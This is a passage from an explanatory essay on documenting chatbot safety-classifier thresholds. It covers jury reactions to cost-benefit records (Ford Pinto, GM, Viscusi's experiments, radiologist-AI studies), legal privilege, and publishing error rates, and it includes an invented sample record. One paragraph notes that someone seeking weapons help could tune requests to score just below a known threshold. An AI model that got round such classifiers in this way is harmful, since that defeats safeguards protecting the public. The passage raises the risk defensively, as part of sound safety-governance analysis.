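On the smaller service, a lawsuit is about twice as likely at A as at B, so it is weak evidence that the company chose A, the laxer setting. On the larger service, a lawsuit is almost certain at either setting, so it is practically no evidence of which one the company chose. ChatGPT is even larger, so a death among its users may show that OpenAI treated one person carelessly, but it can't show whether the classifier misses 5% of suicidal users or 50%.

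The same caution applies to false alarms. The New York Times found a second father, in Texas, whom Google had reported in similar circumstances, and noted that Google had disabled more than 270,000 accounts over child abuse material in 2021. Those figures aren't enough to calculate a false-alarm rate, because nobody knows how many other people were wrongly reported and never spoke to a journalist. To estimate either error rate, a court would need a random sample of cases, including users who never sued.

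## Recording a threshold decision, and how jurors read the record

A company that writes down why it chose a threshold creates evidence for both sides of a lawsuit. The document can prove that the company compared the alternatives before anyone was hurt, but it also proves that the company expected to miss some people and went ahead, which a plaintiff's lawyer can present as indifference to their lives. The economist Kip Viscusi describes this dilemma for car makers in *Corporate risk analysis* (2000). He argues that liability should depend on whether a company struck the right balance between risk and cost, but that jurors may punish it for doing the calculation at all.

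### The Ford Pinto memorandum

In May 1972 a Ford Pinto stalled on a California freeway and caught fire when another car hit it from behind. The driver, Lily Gray, died of her burns, and her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, was permanently disfigured. A jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others. The trial judge cut the punitive award to $3.5 million.

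The case is famous for a 1973 memo in which Ford weighed the costs and benefits of a safer fuel system. Ford put the cost at $11 for each of 12.5 million cars and light trucks, or $137.5 million. The change would prevent 180 deaths, 180 serious burns and 2,100 vehicle fires. Ford valued these benefits at $49.6 million, counting each death as $200,000, so the change looked wasteful. With the other figures unchanged, any value above about $690,000 per death would have reversed the conclusion.

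Popular accounts often get the memo wrong. Ford wrote it for NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, in response to a proposed rule. It dealt with fires after rollovers, not rear-end collisions, and it came after Gray's accident, so it cannot have guided the design of her car. In *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, Viscusi (2015) writes that the memo was still used in court to portray Ford as callous.

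The appeal judges had better evidence of what Ford knew. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), the California Court of Appeal upheld the reduced award, citing crash tests in which the Pinto's tank failed at about 21 miles per hour. It also cited an April 1971 report recommending that Ford delay protective linings, at $4 to $8 a car, from 1974 to 1976 to save $20.9 million. The court described this as "balancing human lives and limbs against corporate profits" and found enough evidence of conscious disregard for safety to support punitive damages.

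A threshold record need not resemble Ford's report if it shows a trade-off between some users' interests and others', but it would resemble the report much more closely if it showed that a lower threshold was rejected to save money on reviewers' wages.

A badly done analysis can also deserve jurors' anger. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages against General Motors (GM) over burns to six people in a Chevrolet Malibu. In 1973 a GM engineer had estimated that preventing fuel-fed fires was worth about $2.20 per new car, and the plaintiffs said that moving the tank would have cost $8.59. "We're just like numbers, I feel, to them," one juror told reporters. But GM had also used the wrong value for a life. Like Ford, it used $200,000, roughly what courts awarded bereaved families for lost income. Economists instead use the value of a statistical life, which they infer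 from the extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs. Viscusi calculates that with the $7 million estimate current at the time of the trial, preventing the fires would have been worth about $77 a car, so GM should have moved the tank.

### Viscusi's mock jurors

Viscusi ran an experiment to test whether jurors would treat a sound analysis any better. He gave 489 adults eligible for jury service a description of a fatal defect in a car's electrical system. In the main versions, the company had not adopted a safer design that would have cost $400 a car, or $40 million in total, and prevented ten deaths. Participants learned that the courts had already awarded the victims' families $800,000 in compensation and that the company had since changed the design. They then read standard jury instructions and decided whether to add punitive damages, and how much. A sequel tested two further versions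 on another 206 people.

| What the company had done | Favoured punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---:|---:|
| No cost-benefit analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $800,000, based on court awards | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $3 million, as NHTSA then did | No lower | $10 million |
| Sequel: a staff engineer's analysis that the company never used | 89% | $3 million |
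| Sequel: analysis used, with an explanation of its benefits | 76% | $1 million |

The third row is the most discouraging for a careful company, because the company there followed the regulator's own method and the median award against it was still ten times as high as for a company that had analysed nothing. Viscusi suggests that the $3 million acted as an anchor, a figure jurors felt they had to exceed to make the company take safety more seriously.

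In the last version, participants read that similar studies had led the company to add stronger doors and stability controls, and that it had chosen other changes that might save more lives for less money. With about 100 people in each version of the sequel, the 13-point difference between the versions is probably not due to chance. The 9-point difference from the company with no analysis could be due to chance, especially because the two groups came from separate studies. A good explanation may therefore cancel the penalty for having done an analysis, but the experiment doesn't show that a company that does an analysis and explains it well is better off than one that does no analysis.

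The participants may also have reasonably objected to the decision itself. The safer design cost $4 million per life saved, which is too much if a life is worth $3 million. But by 2013 the US Department of Transportation valued a life at $9.1 million, and at that value the company should have adopted the safer design.

*The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, MacCoun's published reply to Viscusi, questions Viscusi's explanation more than his results. Viscusi had attributed the results to hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was after learning that it happened. To demonstrate that bias, a researcher has to compare people who know the outcome with people who don't, but all of Viscusi's participants knew it. He also had no evidence that those who read about an analysis thought the accident had been more likely. MacCoun suggests that they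 may instead have rejected the values behind risk analysis.

If MacCoun is right, explaining the odds more clearly will not persuade jurors who think it wrong to trade lives for money. A company might do better to show that lives and welfare are at stake whether the threshold is set higher or lower.

Jurors find it hard to picture the people whom a different choice would have hurt. Viscusi quotes Judge Frank Easterbrook's opinion in a case about an escalator that injured a passenger when somebody pressed its emergency stop button. Easterbrook wrote that the plaintiff "presents himself as a person, not a probability", while jurors cannot see the people who would be hurt if the button were harder to find and use. A false alarm injured that plaintiff, but in most lawsuits over classifiers, as in *Helling v. Carey*, the plaintiff will be someone harmed by a miss.

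### Jurors who learn an AI's error rate

A later experiment tested evidence much more like what a classifier produces. In a study published in May 2025, Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues asked 1,334 American adults to judge a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or lung cancer. Some participants read that an AI system had examined the same scan, and some of those also learned how often the AI was wrong. AZmed, a company that sells AI for radiology, summarises the main figures.

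When the AI had also missed the brain bleed, 50.0% of participants held the radiologist liable, compared with 72.9% when the AI had found it. For lung cancer, the figures were 63.5% and 78.7%. The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, so participants were treating the AI's finding as a warning the radiologist should have heeded.

Participants were more lenient when they learned about the AI's errors. When the AI had found the bleed, learning that half of its alarms were false reduced the share holding the radiologist liable from 72.9% to 48.8%. When the AI had missed the bleed too, learning its false omission rate (the share of scans it passes as clear that do contain a bleed) reduced the share siding with the plaintiff from half to a third, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025).

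The closest parallel to the radiologist is a human reviewer who dismisses a correct flag. At setting A, most flags are false alarms, and jurors who know this might forgive a wrong dismissal more readily. They might be less forgiving of the company, because the radiologist used a tool with a given error rate, whereas a chatbot company chooses its classifier and threshold. A lawyer could blame the company for giving its reviewers too many false alarms to handle.

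The false omission rate could also mislead jurors, because when harm is rare, the rate is tiny even for a classifier that flags nobody. A company that quotes this rate should also report recall.

Jurors also seem to care about the procedure a person followed. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a follow-up with 282 participants, varied how the radiologist worked with the AI. Nearly 75% found that a radiologist who reviewed the scan once had failed in the duty of care, compared with 53% for one who reviewed it twice and reached the same wrong answer. If the two groups were equal in size, the true difference is probably between 11 and 33 percentage points. A record showing that reviewers did a planned second check may help a company even when the check failed, but a second check that never changes an outcome would benefit only the company.

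These experiments are only a rough guide to a trial over a chatbot. Participants read a short description and answered alone, without weeks of testimony, opposing lawyers or a grieving family in the room. MacCoun points out that such simulations can show an effect exists but not how large it would be in real trials. The effect of deliberation is also unclear. MacCoun cites evidence that groups are somewhat less prone to hindsight bias than individuals, but other mock-jury experiments found that deliberation made punitive awards larger and more erratic. The studies also measured different outcomes, since Viscusi asked about punishment and Bernstein about liability. Neither tested a company that had weighed misses against false alarms, so nobody knows whether jurors would find a ratio of unneeded notices to missed people any less cold than a price on a life.

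### What to write down

Leaving no record is a poor answer to the dilemma. The software stores its threshold whether or not anyone explains it, and plaintiffs may obtain the scores, as the allegations in *Raine* suggest. Avoiding records may also discourage useful safety studies, as GM's later history suggests. Staff there learned to avoid the word "defect", and a 315-page investigation report on its faulty ignition switches mentioned no study weighing the safety of the switch against the cost of fixing it. Viscusi estimates that, even counting only the 13 deaths GM then acknowledged, a recall would have been worth $118 million and cost about $100 million. He suspects that fear of lawsuits had discouraged such studies but concedes that nobody has established the link.

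A useful record starts with the harm, its definition and the response that a flag triggers. If a system has more than one response, each needs its own entry.

The record should report error rates with uncertainty intervals and note where the test cases came from. It should also list the realistic alternatives, including the nearest settings on either side, and give the reason for rejecting each. A plaintiff will point to a precaution that was not taken, and a reason written before the injury is more believable than one written for trial. If money influenced the choice, the record should include that, because budget emails will probably reveal it anyway.

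The record should also state who is harmed by each kind of error and identify any group for which the classifier does worse. It should include the name of whoever approved the choice, any serious dissent, and the events that will reopen the decision. Britain's code for intimate-image matching already requires a written record and a review every six months, but a developer can adopt both for any classifier.

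Here is an entry for the example service, which has chosen setting B for its crisis-line notice. The test results are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Harm | A user expresses suicidal thoughts of their own, including a passive wish to be dead. Fiction and worry about another person do not count. |
| Response | The chatbot shows a notice with crisis-line numbers, which the user can dismiss. The flag does not alert staff or restrict the account. |
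| Misses | The classifier flagged 570 of 600 labelled cases, a recall of 95% (95% interval: 93% to 97%). The company expects about 100 misses a week (70 to 140). Most cases came from user reports, so true recall may be lower. |
| False alarms | A trial week produced 51,800 flags. Clinicians read 2,000 at random and judged 73 correct, which implies about 49,900 unneeded notices a week, or 5% of harmless conversations. |
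| Setting A (80% recall, 1% false-positive rate) | Rejected. It would miss about 300 more conversations a week. |
| Middle setting (90% recall, 3% false-positive rate) | Rejected. It would avoid 19,960 unneeded notices a week but miss about 100 more conversations, a saving of about 200 notices per extra miss (140 to 295). |
| Notice in every conversation | Rejected. It would add about 9,500 unneeded notices per extra detection, and users would learn to ignore them. |
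| Value judgment | One more detection is worth at least 300 unneeded notices. This assumes that an undetected user faces harm 10,000 times as bad as an unneeded notice and that the notice prevents at least 3% of it. The company has not yet tested the 3%. |
| Who bears the errors | Missed users may never see a helpline number. People who write about dark subjects may see the notice often. Recall in languages other than English is unknown; results due 1 March 2027. |
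| Approval | Head of safety, 1 December 2026, after advice from two clinicians and a panel of people who have lived through suicidal crises. The head of product preferred the middle setting, to spare writers repeated notices. |
| Reopen | On any change to the classifier, the chatbot, the definition or the response; on entering a new country or age group; if weekly flags leave the range 45,000 to 60,000; otherwise on 1 June 2027. |

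The choice in this entry depends largely on the interval for the middle setting. Setting B is better than the middle setting only if each extra detection is worth the unneeded notices that come with it, and there could be as many as 295 of those per detection. A company that valued a detection at 250 unneeded notices could not have chosen between the two settings on this evidence and would have needed more labelled cases.

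A plaintiff's lawyer would quote the admission about the 3% first, but it is still worth including. Even without it, the lawyer would ask whether the notice works, and a company that had identified the gap and scheduled a test is in a better position than one that had never considered the question. The entry also puts no price on a life that jurors could use as an anchor, and it records a decision to accept more false alarms to reach more people. A file of such entries would give the company the kind of history that seems to have helped in Viscusi's sequel.

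### Legal privilege

A company might try to keep the record from plaintiffs by sending it through its lawyers. In the United States, attorney–client privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice. It does not protect the underlying facts, as the Supreme Court held in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), so engineers would still have to answer questions about the threshold and its error rates. Courts are also sceptical of ordinary business documents that carry a legal label. After a data breach at Capital One in 2019, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over a consultant's report on the causes, even though the bank's lawyers had commissioned it. The court reasoned that the bank would have wanted a similar report for business reasons.

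A company generally cannot use a document to prove its care while withholding that document from the other side as privileged. It is therefore sensible to write the threshold record as a business document that outsiders will eventually read, and to keep the lawyers' advice about liability in a separate file.

Viscusi would change the law instead. His proposal applies to analyses that follow federal procedures and use the government's value of a statistical life. If the safety feature failed the test, the company could show the analysis to the jury, but the plaintiff could not introduce it separately. If the feature passed and the company still left it out, the analysis would have no protection. This would encourage companies to do the analysis. It would be hard to apply to classifiers, though, because no agency has published a value for an unneeded crisis notice or a mistaken police visit.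 Companies would supply their own values, so they could choose whatever ratio suited them and still be protected. Plaintiffs would also lose some of their best evidence of what a company knew.

### Publishing the threshold

Publication would let users learn what a flag leads to, researchers challenge the error rates, and competitors copy a better method. The main argument for secrecy is that publication could help people evade the classifier. If someone seeking help with a weapon knew the threshold and could see or estimate the scores, they could adjust a request until it scored just below the threshold.

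A cut-off score such as 0.31 is of little use to anyone without the model that produced it. A company can therefore withhold the cut-off and its examples of missed cases while publishing the response, the recall, the false-positive rate and the date of the next review. Regulators and outside auditors can see the withheld details in confidence. Anthropic has published refusal rates for its weapons classifiers and, for one of them, the limits on false positives that it used to set the thresholds.

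Secrecy is harder to justify for a crisis notice. Few people gain anything by evading a banner, and those who want to can already learn from experience which remarks trigger it. People are more likely to try to evade detection if the company responds by calling the police, but users have a particularly strong interest in knowing about that response before they confide in a chatbot. A company could publish the policy and keep only the score secret.

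Companies need to keep their published performance figures current. If a company advertises 95% recall and recall falls to 80% after its user base changes, the claim may become deceptive under consumer-protection law. Publishing a figure with a date, a test population and an uncertainty interval is safer than making a general promise.

### When an internal standard becomes the yardstick

A plaintiff can also measure the company against its own written standard. Suppose the specimen's weekly flags fall to 40,000 in March and nobody reopens the decision until July. A family whose relative died in May would not need an expert to explain what a reasonable company does when flags fall, because this company had already written down what it would do.

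American courts often let jurors see a defendant's internal rules, but breaking such a rule is not automatically negligence. In *Wal-Mart Stores v. Wright* (2002), a customer slipped on a puddle, and the trial judge told jurors they could treat the store's manual as evidence of what the store itself considered ordinary care. The Indiana Supreme Court held that this instruction was wrong, because the legal test is what a reasonable person would do, and a company may set itself a higher standard. The court worried that allowing the instruction would discourage companies from doing so.

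The ruling gives a company some protection for ambitious targets, but jurors who see a broken promise may still hold it against the company. A deliberately weak standard would be no safer, since a plaintiff could use it to show how little the company aimed for. It is better to separate targets from commitments. Recall depends partly on how users write, so a company cannot guarantee recall above 90%, but it can promise to investigate within two weeks of learning that recall has fallen below that level. It should assign the investigation to a named person.
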